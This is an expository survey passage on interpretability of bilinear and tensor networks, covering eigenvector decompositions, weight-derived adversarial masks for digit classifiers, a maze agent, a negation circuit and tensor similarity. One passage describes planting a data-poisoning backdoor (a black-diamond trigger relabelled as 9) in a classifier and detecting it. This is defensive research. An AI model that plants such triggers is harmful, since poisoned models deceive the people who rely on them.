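People are good at seeing meaning in pictures, so a stronger test is whether the eigenvectors reveal a rule that someone else put into the network. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a small convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, and challenged others to recover it. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found that the network gave one label to images similar to a particular "1" or to its negative, and the other label to everything else. They needed the data, a hint image, pictures of what activates each of 200 neurons, and some trial and error. Their formula matched the network's labels on 96.2% of images.

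Pearce and colleagues could not analyse the original network because it isn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear model on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its two output scores. One positive eigenvalue stood out, and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector, which was enough for the task by itself, had the shape of the target "1" in its positive region and the background in its negative region. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit details of the training set and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

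Reading this from the weights took far less work than the original solution. The rule suited the method unusually well, however. In the formula of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, an image gets a similarity score s and belongs to the "everything else" group if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762. The middle of that range is −12,533.5 and it extends 4,771.5 either way, so the rule for the other group is

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

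This is one square compared with a threshold, and a single eigenvector computes a square. Unlike the other tasks, this one needed biases, to supply the shift and the threshold. A rule that combined many pixels in some other way would have been a harder test. The solution was also already public, so the researchers knew what they were looking for.

### Attacks built from the weights

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design adversarial masks, which are patterns that make the network misclassify an image they are added to. If the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to, an attacker should be able to use them to work out what to add.

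Adding the eigenvector itself is a poor attack because it also raises the scores of other digits. The eigenvectors for the digit 3 are at right angles to one another, but they overlap with those for other digits. The researchers therefore looked for a mask that has an overlap of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set, the top ten positive ones. The pseudoinverse, a standard matrix operation, gives all such masks at once. With only two eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for (1, 0) is (1, −0.75), which has no overlap with the other vector but no longer looks much like the one it targets. The digit mask likewise didn't resemble a 3, although its eigenvector did.

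The masks lowered accuracy and made the network answer "3", both to a greater extent than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, even though training had included noise. For a network without regularisation, the researchers restricted the mask to edge pixels that are on in fewer than 1% of images, and the mask still worked. The overfitting they had seen in the pictures was therefore a real weakness of the network.

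This is better evidence than the appearance of the eigenvectors, because it tests a prediction about behaviour. Constructing a mask requires neither training nor running the network, although choosing the edge pixels required dataset statistics. Shuffled pixels are an easy baseline to beat, since shuffling destroys every stroke and shape. A comparison with masks found by ordinary optimisation would have shown how much of the network's vulnerability the eigenvectors capture.

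### More than one layer

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg extended the decomposition to an MNIST model with two bilinear layers by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it. In the last layer, each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvector. For 6 and 9, the positive eigenvector traced back to sharp lines specific to the digit, and the negative one to vague shapes resembling it. The researchers guessed, but did not test, that the network lowers the score for 6 when an image roughly resembles one, and that only a real 6 has the precise lines needed to overcome this.

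Dooms and colleagues used SVHN, the photographs of house numbers mentioned earlier, on which a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy. Their bilinear networks of one to four layers reached 83.8% to 86.5%, compared with 85.7% to 88.0% for ReLU networks. They could remove about 70% of the three-layer model's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Because its first two layers were nearly linear, they could trace each digit's top eigenvector in the last layer back to the pixels, and the results look like typical digits.

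The structure appeared only when the researchers accounted for how the rest of the network used each layer's output. Decomposing each layer separately would have missed it, because no layer, analyzed alone, had a small number of important dimensions.

### Measuring instead of looking

Dooms and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often pick attractive examples and draw conclusions from them. The image studies are open to this criticism because their evidence of readability comes mostly from looking at the pictures.

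Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, unintentionally show that a good picture of an eigenvector proves little. They put a nonlinearity back into one branch of the layer, hoping to improve performance while keeping the eigenvectors readable. Their function is roughly the identity for small values, but it maps 2 to about 1, and its output never exceeds 2. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.2% on Fashion-MNIST and hardly changed on MNIST. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and no similarity fell below 0.5.

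Abohwo and Mosen conclude that the new layer is as interpretable as a bilinear one, and the two layers give nearly the same pictures. But the new layer's output is not a quadratic function of its input, so the sum over eigenvectors only approximates that output. The pictures describe the computation exactly only for the bilinear layer.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare models without relying on visual inspection. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between two models' symmetric tensors, weighted to reflect how well the models' outputs would agree on average if the inputs were Gaussian noise. Comparing the slices for a single class shows whether the computation for that class has changed. They trained a one-layer bilinear model on SVHN, first on the digits 0 to 4 and then with one more digit at a time, and later removed the 9s and brought them back. The slices for 9 from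 all the stages without 9s were similar to one another and nearly unrelated to those from the stages with 9s.

They then hid a backdoor in the training data by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The model learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while test accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. To see which methods notice the change, they compared saved copies of the model from before and after, and subtracted the average similarity between the two periods from the average similarity within them:

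| what is compared | drop in similarity across the change |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| whole tensor | 0.24 |
| tensor slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last row gives the clearest signal, but getting it requires knowing about the diamond. The tensor slice identifies the affected digit without that knowledge, but it has to be compared with the slice from an earlier version of the model, and it doesn't show what pattern triggers the backdoor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than explaining them. Decomposing the difference between the two slices into eigenvectors would be a natural way to look for the trigger.

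### An agent in a maze

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents receive the game as an image and process it with convolutions, layers that apply the same small filter at every position. A bilinear convolution multiplies the results of two filters. At each position, it is an ordinary bilinear layer whose input is a small patch of the image, so the same decomposition applies. The resulting eigenvectors are small filters, which the researchers call eigenfilters.

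They started from a simplified version of IMPALA, a common architecture for game-playing agents, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. On the easy setting of four games from the ProcGen benchmark (Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball), the bilinear agent matched and sometimes beat the ReLU agent. Each bilinear convolution has two filters instead of one, which may explain some of the advantage.

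The analysis uses the maze game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers on the network's activations, to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. Most probes were almost perfect, which isn't surprising because the cheese is visible in the image. Their accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

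To connect a probe to the model's weights, Oozeer and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to separate the probe's channels from its spatial positions. They then used the most important channel direction as the output direction for the preceding bilinear convolution. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other parts of the maze. The top negative eigenfilter cancelled much of the response elsewhere and left the response at the cheese. Together they act as a cheese detector, much as the two eigenvectors of an AND gate work together. But the top channel direction explained only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and explaining 90% took 16 directions.

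The causal evidence comes from removing eigenfilters and having the agent play 20 fixed mazes, with at most 200 steps each. When the researchers kept only the top two eigenfilters for each output channel, in the last convolution or in all of them, the agent performed as well as before. This result follows from algebra, so it isn't strong evidence for a compact description. Each output channel of these convolutions is a single product of two linear functions, which has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters removes nothing. Oozeer and colleagues observed that the individual channels had only two eigenvalues and concluded that the channels were not an informative basis.

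With only one eigenfilter per channel, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves, which shows that the positive and negative filters have to work together.

The result for the agent's actions is more informative. An action's score combines many hidden units of the final bilinear layer, and the action's matrix has many sizeable eigenvalues, one of them much larger than the rest. When the researchers kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent's success rate stayed near 100%. But success rate is a forgiving measure, because the agent also solved the mazes, in more steps, after the researchers removed the whole last bilinear convolution. None of these ablations removed the cheese detector, so it is still unknown whether the agent relies on it to find the cheese.

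Oozeer and colleagues found the eigenvectors hard to interpret without data, and the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly usually didn't help. In the digit models, a picture of the eigenvector was often enough because its entries corresponded to pixels. The agent's later layers take the channels of earlier layers as input, and the researchers had to train a probe on labelled mazes to determine what a filter in those layers was for.

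## What do the tables show inside language models?

The middle layers of a language model are as hard to label as the later layers of the maze agent that Oozeer and colleagues studied. To get labels, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the vectors entering and leaving the MLPs of bilinear transformers. They then computed the interactions between the two sets of latents and looked for some that a person could explain.

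### The models and their dictionaries

All the features that the paper describes individually come from the six-layer model mentioned earlier. It has about 33 million parameters, and Pearce and colleagues trained it on about two billion tokens of TinyStories. To make it easy to study, they removed duplicate stories (about 20% of the collection) and corrupted text, and built a tokenizer with only 4,096 tokens, all in lower case. A network trained only on simple children's stories probably needs fewer features than one trained on the web, and people can label them more easily.

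To compute statistics over many latents, the researchers also used two models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. One has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters. Both follow GPT-2's design, except that their MLPs are bilinear.

Most of the experiments use SAEs with four latents per dimension and 30 latents active on each token. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that these SAEs are quite narrow and say they chose them for simplicity.

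### A circuit for "not"

The circuit that the paper presents in detail computes two output latents in layer 4 of the small model. Both respond to negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", but the "not-good" latent makes positive words ("good", "safe", "nice") more likely to come next, while the "not-bad" latent makes negative ones ("bad", "hurt", "sad") more likely. The names are easier to understand from the stories that activate the latents most. The not-good latent responds to a story in which Lily's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe, which describes a bad situation with a positive word after "not". The not-bad latent responds to a story in which a character is scared of collecting lemons but doesn't give up.

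To see how the layer produces the not-good latent, Pearce and colleagues listed the 15 strongest interactions among its input latents. A negation feature and a sentiment feature have a strong positive interaction, while a feature for the opposite sentiment interacts negatively. (The paper is inconsistent about the main group of sentiment features, describing them first as boosting negative words and then as positive. Most of their labels in the appendix, such as "dangerous actions" and "a bad turn", are negative.) The listed interactions are far larger than usual, since interactions between different input latents have a standard deviation of only 0.004.

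The same features have negligible self-interactions, so both must be active to activate the not-good latent, as in an AND gate. If a self-interaction were large, a very sad passage could activate the latent without any negation.

### Two eigenvalues, one product

The interaction matrix of the not-good latent has two eigenvalues that stand well apart from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. If p and n are the input's components along the two eigenvectors, the latent's score is roughly

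0.62p² − 0.66n²

A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector responds strongly. The table below shows the arithmetic with made-up feature positions. The sentiment feature adds 0.4 to both p and n, the negation feature adds 0.4 to p and −0.4 to n, and the opposite sentiment adds −0.4 to both.

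| active features | positive term | negative term | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| negation | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| sentiment and negation | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| opposite sentiment and negation | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

The two squares also factor into a single product, (0.79p + 0.81n)(0.79p − 0.81n), whose factors correspond to two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.03). In this approximation, the trained layer computes y = ab, the textbook example of an interaction, where a is roughly the sentiment and b is roughly the negation. One hidden unit could compute this product, but Pearce and colleagues do not report how many of the layer's 2,048 units take part.

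The last row of the table suggests that the not-good and not-bad latents come from the same product, which can be positive or negative. The decoder directions of the two output latents are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975, so the layer apparently moves its output along almost a single line, one way for not-good and the other way for not-bad. The SAE uses a separate latent for each direction because an active latent normally has a positive value.

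These labels all depend on the SAEs, so the researchers also compared the eigenvectors with two directions whose meaning they knew independently. One was the difference between the model's output vectors for "bad" and "good". The other was the MLP's input when the text is only the word "not". Each direction fell among the group of features that matched its meaning.

### What two eigenvectors leave out

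The score from the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation across all tokens, and 0.76 on tokens where the latent is active. A straight-line fit would explain 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively (the squares of the correlations). Correlation does not depend on scale, so halving every prediction would not change it.

Much of the remainder probably comes from interactions that are individually small. Thirty active input latents form 435 pairs. If their table entries were independent and all activations were equal, the sum would vary about 21 times as much as a single entry (21 is roughly the square root of 435). A single interaction would therefore have to be about 21 times the usual size to match the combined effect of the ordinary ones. A list of the 15 strongest interactions can therefore make sense and still miss a good part of what determines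 the score.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can reveal at its best. They also tested it only by correlation. To test it causally, they would have to remove the negation feature, or the two eigenvectors, from the running model and check whether positive words become less likely after "not". They ran a test of this kind on the digit classifiers, using adversarial masks, but not on language models.

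### Low rank across many latents

One hand-picked latent can't show how often a few eigenvectors are enough, so Pearce and colleagues approximated the output latents of all three models at about two thirds of their depth. With a single eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily as they added more. With two, most latents had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine latents from the largest model, seven were above 0.75, one was at 0.72 and one was at 0.46. The poor correlations were mostly for latents with low activations.

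The researchers computed these correlations only over tokens on which a latent is active, because they wanted to concentrate on large activations and found that noise dominates the other tokens. There is a case for this restriction, because the eigenvectors approximate the latent's score before TopK, which sets most scores to zero. Including the other tokens would mostly compare a varying number with a constant zero.

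But leaving out those tokens also hides false alarms, where the eigenvectors predict a strong activation and the latent is off. In the small model's dictionary, the average latent is active on only 1.5% of tokens (30 divided by 2,048). The correlations therefore measure how well the eigenvectors predict the strength of an activation when the latent is active, which is easier than predicting when it will be active. The not-good latent's correlation across all tokens is 0.66, which is somewhat reassuring. For the other latents, the paper reports only that correlations are generally lower when the latent is inactive.

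A low-rank latent isn't necessarily interpretable. Someone still has to work out what its eigenvectors represent, and one eigenvector may mix several meanings, as in the digit models. Pearce and colleagues explain one circuit in detail but don't estimate how many other latents they could explain the same way.

### Training the dictionary for longer

The accuracy of the approximations depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the MLP output of layer 12 in their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs had 16 latents per dimension instead of four. They then measured how well two eigenvectors approximated each latent, using 100,000 activations and leaving out latents active fewer than ten times.

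| relative training time | reconstruction error | loss recovered | mean correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction error and loss recovered are the usual measures of an SAE's quality. Deleting a layer's output raises the model's loss, and loss recovered is normally the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. Over a 16-fold increase in training, both measures improved by only about a tenth, while the mean correlation more than tripled. The SAEs with little training had two distinct groups of latents, one with low correlations and one with high. Longer training shifted the distribution upwards until the groups were no longer distinct. How often a latent was active was only weakly related to its correlation,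 so rare latents don't explain the difference.

The network's weights were the same in all five cases. The formula reproduces each latent's score exactly when every eigenvector is kept, however little the SAE has been trained. A low correlation when only two are kept therefore means that the latent's interaction matrix is spread over many eigenvectors. So the same layer can look simple or complicated depending on which output directions a researcher examines, and here those directions come from the SAE.

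This is partly good news for the method, because the barely trained SAEs show that not every direction in the layer's output has a simple interaction matrix. If every direction did, we could learn nothing about the latents from the high correlations. One plausible reading is that, with more training, the latents settle on directions that the layer computes from a few ingredients. Pearce and colleagues suspect a "hidden" transition near convergence, but they don't explain it.

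The standard measures barely reflect the change. A researcher who had stopped after the first SAE would have had a dictionary that looked nearly as good as the last one, and would have concluded that the layer's interactions don't reduce to a few patterns. There is also no sign that the process had finished, since the last doubling still raised the mean correlation from 0.52 to 0.59. That is still below the values for the narrower dictionaries. The paper does not discuss this gap, which could come from the dictionary's width, the choice of layer or the amount of training.

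The best of these SAEs recovered only 66% of the loss. By the usual definition, this means that replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss about a third as much as deleting the output does. Even an exact table of interactions between latents therefore omits the effects of whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### What "from the weights alone" covers

Pearce and colleagues say in their abstract that they identify small circuits in language models "directly from the weights alone". This was true of the rule for quotation marks in the earlier one-layer model, where the labels came from the tokens.

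The analysis of the six-layer model depends on data at several points. Each SAE was trained on activations from about 150 million tokens. The output SAE supplies the direction that defines the interaction matrix, and the input SAE supplies the names for what the eigenvectors respond to, which people chose by reading the passages that most activated each latent. Computing the correlations also required running the model. Only the steps from an output direction to the matrix and from the matrix to its eigenvectors use weights alone. Pearce and colleagues list the reliance on SAEs among their limitations, so the disagreement is mainly with the wording of the abstract.

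Those steps in between are still useful, because a researcher who has the features needs no further data to find the links between them. The weights also limit the error of a truncated account. If a reader keeps the two eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, the error in the score is at most the third-largest absolute value times the squared length of the input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on what a circuit omits could lead to safety guarantees, though they don't calculate any. Such a bound would hold even for text unlike anything in the SAE's training data, although the dictionary might have no latent, and therefore no name, for a direction that the text involves.

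Some less detailed questions don't require an SAE. Tensor similarity, a measure developed by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, compares two models through their weights, without a dictionary or a dataset. In their language experiment, they compared 101 copies of a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, saved during training on The Pile, a large collection of text. Existing measures, such as comparisons of outputs or raw weights, separated only the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity divided the training into several periods with sharp boundaries.

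Nobody has independently established where those boundaries should be, so a sharper picture isn't necessarily more accurate. A bilinear layer trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) provided a better check, because earlier work had established which algorithm networks learn for this task. Tensor similarity still showed changes in the layer after accuracy on new sums had jumped to 100%, consistent with the algorithm's frequencies settling only near the end of training. But a similarity score doesn't identify which features interact, and it gives equal weight to every direction in the input space, including any that real text never uses.

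### Larger models and interventions

Pearce and colleagues conclude that reading weights is viable "even for large language models", but their evidence comes from models with at most 335 million parameters. Little work has followed up on this conclusion. Tarasov and colleagues describe interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods in language models and discuss only two other substantial projects, neither of which extends the negation experiment. PolySAE adds products of latents to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, so that the dictionary can distinguish a compound concept from the mere co-occurrence of its parts. These interactions belong to the dictionary rather than to a layer of the network. TensorLens writes a whole transformer as one large tensor, but that tensor changes with the input, so it isn't a fixed table.

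In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights, without activation data, to interpret SAE features in larger standard models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and tested their claims by removing selected features. They found that a feature's role depends on its depth, and that features in the middle layers are the most involved in attention. Their SAEs were still trained on activations, and the models have no bilinear tensor from which to read how pairs of features combine.

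## Does exactness survive in a deep network?

The negation circuit lies entirely within layer 4. Its table shows how that layer combines its input features, but earlier layers have already built those features from others. To explain the model's output in terms of the input text, a reader would have to join the tables of all six layers and account for attention.

### How the degree grows

Suppose that one bilinear layer computes u = ab and v = cd + e from five features (the lone e comes from a bias), and that the next layer multiplies the two results:

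uv = abcd + abe

Each layer is quadratic, but together they produce a term of degree four, which multiplies four features. The formula is still exact for every input, but it no longer gives one fixed number for each pair of features. The mixed second derivative of uv with respect to a and b is cd + e, so the interaction between a and b depends on three other features, much as it depended on a third input in the ReLU example. A complete table for two layers must list combinations of up to four features.

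Every further layer doubles the degree, so L layers can reach degree 2ᴸ. For bilinear layers of width 512 with biases, the number of distinct terms in a single output grows as follows:

| bilinear layers | highest degree | distinct terms per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,841 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 6 | 64 | about 10⁸⁶ |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10⁶⁹⁶ |

The number of weights grows only linearly with the number of layers, so training can't set these terms independently. The weights determine every term, so in that sense the table for twelve layers exists, but nobody could write it out.

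### An early attempt at Redwood Research

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this growth in 2022 in work they never published. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He rewrote the models as sums of first-order terms (the effects of single words), second-order terms, third-order terms and so on. The method worked better on polynomial language models than on the standard architecture of the time, so his experience bears directly on bilinear networks. By the fifth order, the expressions were so large that the team had to write special code to make computing them feasible.

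The terms were hard to compute, and the lower-order ones turned out to be a jumble of small rules. Capitalisation shifted the attention slightly, one term subtracted part of another, and an MLP added further effects. Greenblatt found no short way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He now thinks the approach probably doesn't match how the models work.

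Greenblatt's account is from memory, without published numbers, and he criticizes some of his own choices. But he picked his target because it accounts for a relatively large part of the model's loss, whereas Pearce and colleagues cherry-picked the negation circuit. His experience suggests that an exact list of terms can be unreadable even at orders where it is feasible to compute.

Logan Riggs, one of the few researchers working on polynomial transformers, agrees that expanding them term by term would fail because the number of terms grows too quickly. The alternative is to leave each layer's weights in factored form and ask only questions that don't require the full list of terms. This works if every part of the network is a polynomial, but several parts of a standard transformer aren't.

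### Attention without the softmax

Researchers call a model a tensor network if it consists only of additions and multiplications of weight arrays. They call a transformer built this way a tensor transformer. Residual connections fit this definition exactly because they only add a layer's input to its output. They carry lower-degree terms past each layer without raising the polynomial's degree, so the final polynomial contains terms of many degrees.

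Attention needs a new design. In standard attention, the dot product of one token's query vector with another token's key vector gives a score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Neither the exponential nor the division is polynomial, so Sharkey's expansion of a one-layer transformer had to take the attention weights as given.

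Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

weight = (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂)

The head then sums the tokens' value vectors using these weights, as usual. Queries, keys and values are all linear in the tokens' vectors, so the result has degree five, with four factors from each weight and one from the value. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

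The causal mask stops a token from attending to later tokens, and rotary embeddings encode positions by rotating the queries and keys. Both depend only on position, so they enter the polynomial as constants and don't raise its degree. A block of bilinear attention followed by a bilinear layer therefore has degree ten, and a stack of twelve such blocks has degree one trillion.

### The trouble with normalisation

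Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers to keep training stable. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Division and square roots aren't polynomial operations, but Riggs counts RMSNorm as a tensor network and defers the explanation to later work.

There is a limited sense in which the normalisation does little harm. If s is the root mean square of x, a bilinear layer B without biases gives

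B(x/s) = B(x)/s²

and s² is the mean of the squared entries of x, which is a polynomial. The output is then a ratio of two polynomials. The layer's interaction table stays as it was, and the input affects it only through one overall factor. With biases this is no longer true, because the linear terms are divided by s and the quadratic ones by s², so their balance changes from input to input. A residual connection has a similar effect, since it adds the rescaled output to a vector that nobody has rescaled.

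Riggs's own language models, which have about 500 million parameters, also normalise the queries and keys. This divides each attention score by the lengths of its query and key vectors. Those lengths vary between token pairs, so they can't be taken out as a common factor. Riggs accepts that this part is not a tensor network.

Two papers avoid the problem by normalising less. Dooms and colleagues train image classifiers that divide by an average over the whole batch of images. After training, that average is a fixed number, which they multiply into a neighbouring weight matrix, so the digit scores are exactly polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise their language model only once, just before the output, dividing the whole sequence by a single number computed from the first token's hidden vector. Because of the causal mask, that number is the same for all texts that begin with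 the same token. It can make predictions more or less confident but can't change which token ranks first.

Riggs argues that a model can be mostly a tensor network and keep most of the benefits. *Reading Why* (2026) offers some evidence about what is lost when part of a model is not a tensor network. It uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, to trace a polynomial attention model's score for a text back to individual words. For a polynomial, a finite number of points on the path gives the exact sum.

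Replacing the bilinear feed-forward part with a GELU one changed accuracy little (from 79.0% to 77.1%), but the credits for the words no longer added up to the score. With 256 points on the path, the median gap between their sum and the score was 0.004 and the largest was 6. The credits' agreement with human annotators also fell, from 0.53 to 0.46. In theory, Integrated Gradients credits add up to the score in any smooth network, so the gap is a numerical error that a finer calculation would shrink. The lower agreement with annotators is more serious, but one substitution isn't enough to tell whether it comes from losing the polynomial or from some other effect of GELU.

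*TensorLens* (2026) keeps all the ordinary parts of the network, including normalisation, but its table changes with the input. The table is a tensor that links every coordinate at every position to every other, so 512 tokens at a width of 768 require about 155 billion entries.

### Decomposing a deep network without building its table

Dooms and colleagues give the most detailed method for working with the factored form. They call their house-number classifiers χ-nets, for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable" networks. The main one has a linear embedding into 256 dimensions, three bilinear layers with biases, and a linear output that scores each digit. Without biases, every term would have degree eight, and the network would do poorly on problems that depend on simpler combinations.

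The method uses the fact that copying is the only nonlinear step in such a network. A bilinear layer is linear in each of its two factors, and it becomes quadratic because both factors receive the same vector. The network therefore unfolds into a tree. The last layer takes two copies of the second layer's output, which require four copies of the first layer's output and eight copies of the image. All copies of a layer share the same weights. The output is linear in each of the eight copies of the image, so the standard tools for linear maps apply. Multiplying out the tree would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries for every digit, even in the 256 embedded dimensions.

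Decomposing each layer separately is cheap but can mislead. One can rotate the hidden vector between two layers and undo the rotation in the next layer, which changes both tables and leaves the network's function as it was. Part of what a single layer's table contains is therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues chooses the coordinates by their effect on the whole network, in three steps:

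1. *Orthogonalisation* works upwards from the image. It factors each layer's weights into a part with orthonormal rows and a remainder, keeps the first part, and multiplies the remainder into both inputs of the next layer. The function stays the same, and all differences in scale move to the top of the network.
2. *Diagonalisation* works back down. For each connection between layers, it computes a Gram matrix with one row and one column per hidden dimension. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new coordinates, and the eigenvalues measure how much each one contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Since the lower layers are now orthonormal, each Gram matrix follows from the one above it.
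3. *Truncation* drops the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues.

The method scales much better with depth than with width. Its running time is proportional to the depth and to the fourth power of the width, and its memory use grows with the cube of the width. A width of 256 requires arrays of about 17 million numbers, and a width of 4,096, common in language models, would require 69 billion.

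It also has an error bound. To keep the relative error of the whole tensor below ε, each connection may lose at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of its squared norm. The denominator is the number of connections in the unfolded tree, which is 15 for three layers and 8,191 for twelve. For a 10% error, each connection may therefore lose about 0.07% of its squared norm with three layers and about 0.0001% with twelve. The bound limits the error in the tensor's entries, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the model's loss to future work.

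### What the three-layer model turned out to compute

The effective dimension of a connection is roughly the number of directions that matter there. The two approaches give very different values:

| | after the embedding | after layer 1 | after layer 2 | after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each layer separately | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

A value below 2 would mean that only the constant matters in the products, so the layer is linear. The first two connections come close to this. When Dooms and colleagues left out the constant, they found about 14 dimensions at every connection, and they take this number to be a property of the dataset. They could also remove about 90% of the dimensions with a small drop in accuracy, and the loss even dipped at that point. They suspect that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental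 correlations, but they haven't tested this.

The directions at the bottom of the network look like edge detectors and rough digits. In the last layer, the second positive eigenvector for a digit often shows its most prominent stroke, and the negative ones tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another. For a 5, this stroke closes the top, which would make it look like a 9.

In one of the paper's examples, the network was shown a 3 that resembled a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but a long tail of negative features lowered the score for 9 just enough for the network to answer "3". A reader who kept only the top few eigenvectors would have predicted the wrong digit. This can happen even when accuracy stays good after truncation, because accuracy is an average over many images and most of them are not close calls.

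The results also provide little evidence about interactions that span several layers. The polynomial could have included terms of degree eight, but the first two layers are mostly linear, so the trained network is close to one quadratic layer on top of a linear map. A χ-net with a single bilinear layer was only 1.6 points less accurate. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions across layers that will be harder to interpret. The χ-nets were also 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than ReLU networks, despite the claim of equal accuracy in the paper's abstract.

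### Comparing two networks exactly

Tensor similarity, which earlier sections used to detect a backdoor and to divide a training run into periods, asks less of the factored form. It doesn't require anyone to read the polynomial, only to measure how close two polynomials are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it as a cosine:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the average product of the two models' outputs when the inputs are Gaussian noise, and ‖A‖² is ⟨A, A⟩. No sampling is necessary, because the average has a formula in terms of the weights. For two quadratic functions with symmetric interaction matrices Q and R, it is

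2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term compares the matrices entry by entry, and the second multiplies the two average outputs. The functions x₁² and x₂², for example, have no entry in common, but their similarity is 1/3 because neither is ever negative.

For deep networks, the calculation goes through both models one layer at a time. It keeps a matrix G that records how strongly each hidden coordinate of one model overlaps with each hidden coordinate of the other. G starts as the identity, since both models receive the same input. If a layer of the first model has the matrices W, V and P, and the matching layer of the second has W′, V′ and P′, the next G is

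P [(WGW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGV′ᵀ) + (WGV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGW′ᵀ)] P′ᵀ

The two terms in the brackets cover the two ways of pairing the factors, so swapping W and V in one model doesn't change the result. After the last layer, the trace of G gives the inner product. The algorithm uses only matrix multiplication, and the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. For a single layer, the result is the term 2 tr(QR), so the algorithm as printed leaves out the average outputs.

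Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' central guarantee is that the similarity between two models is 1 exactly when one computes a positive multiple of the other's function. This requires treating all copies of the input in the unfolded tree as interchangeable, which in a deep network would mean building the full tensor. To avoid this, they symmetrise each layer separately, but then the guarantee holds in only one direction.

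In a deep network, two identical functions can get a similarity of 0. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer, and another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. If the second layer of each multiplies the two results, both networks compute x₁x₂x₃x₄. But their first layers have no product in common, so G is zero after one step, and so is the similarity. A score of 1 still shows that the functions match, but a low score doesn't show that they differ. This is probably harmless for saved copies of a model from a single training run, which are unlikely to regroup their products so completely. It is a greater concern for models trained separately.

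The problem doesn't arise in a one-layer model, where the measure allows comparisons that raw weights don't. The researchers also trained a second house-number classifier from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. The difference between its two tensors represents what changed when it learned the digit 9. They compared this difference with the original model at each stage of its training. The similarity fell when they removed the 9s from the original model's training data and recovered when they restored them. Comparing raw weight matrices would work poorly here, because models trained from different random starts generally do the same computation with different hidden units. Comparing outputs would avoid that problem, but the result would depend on the choice of images.

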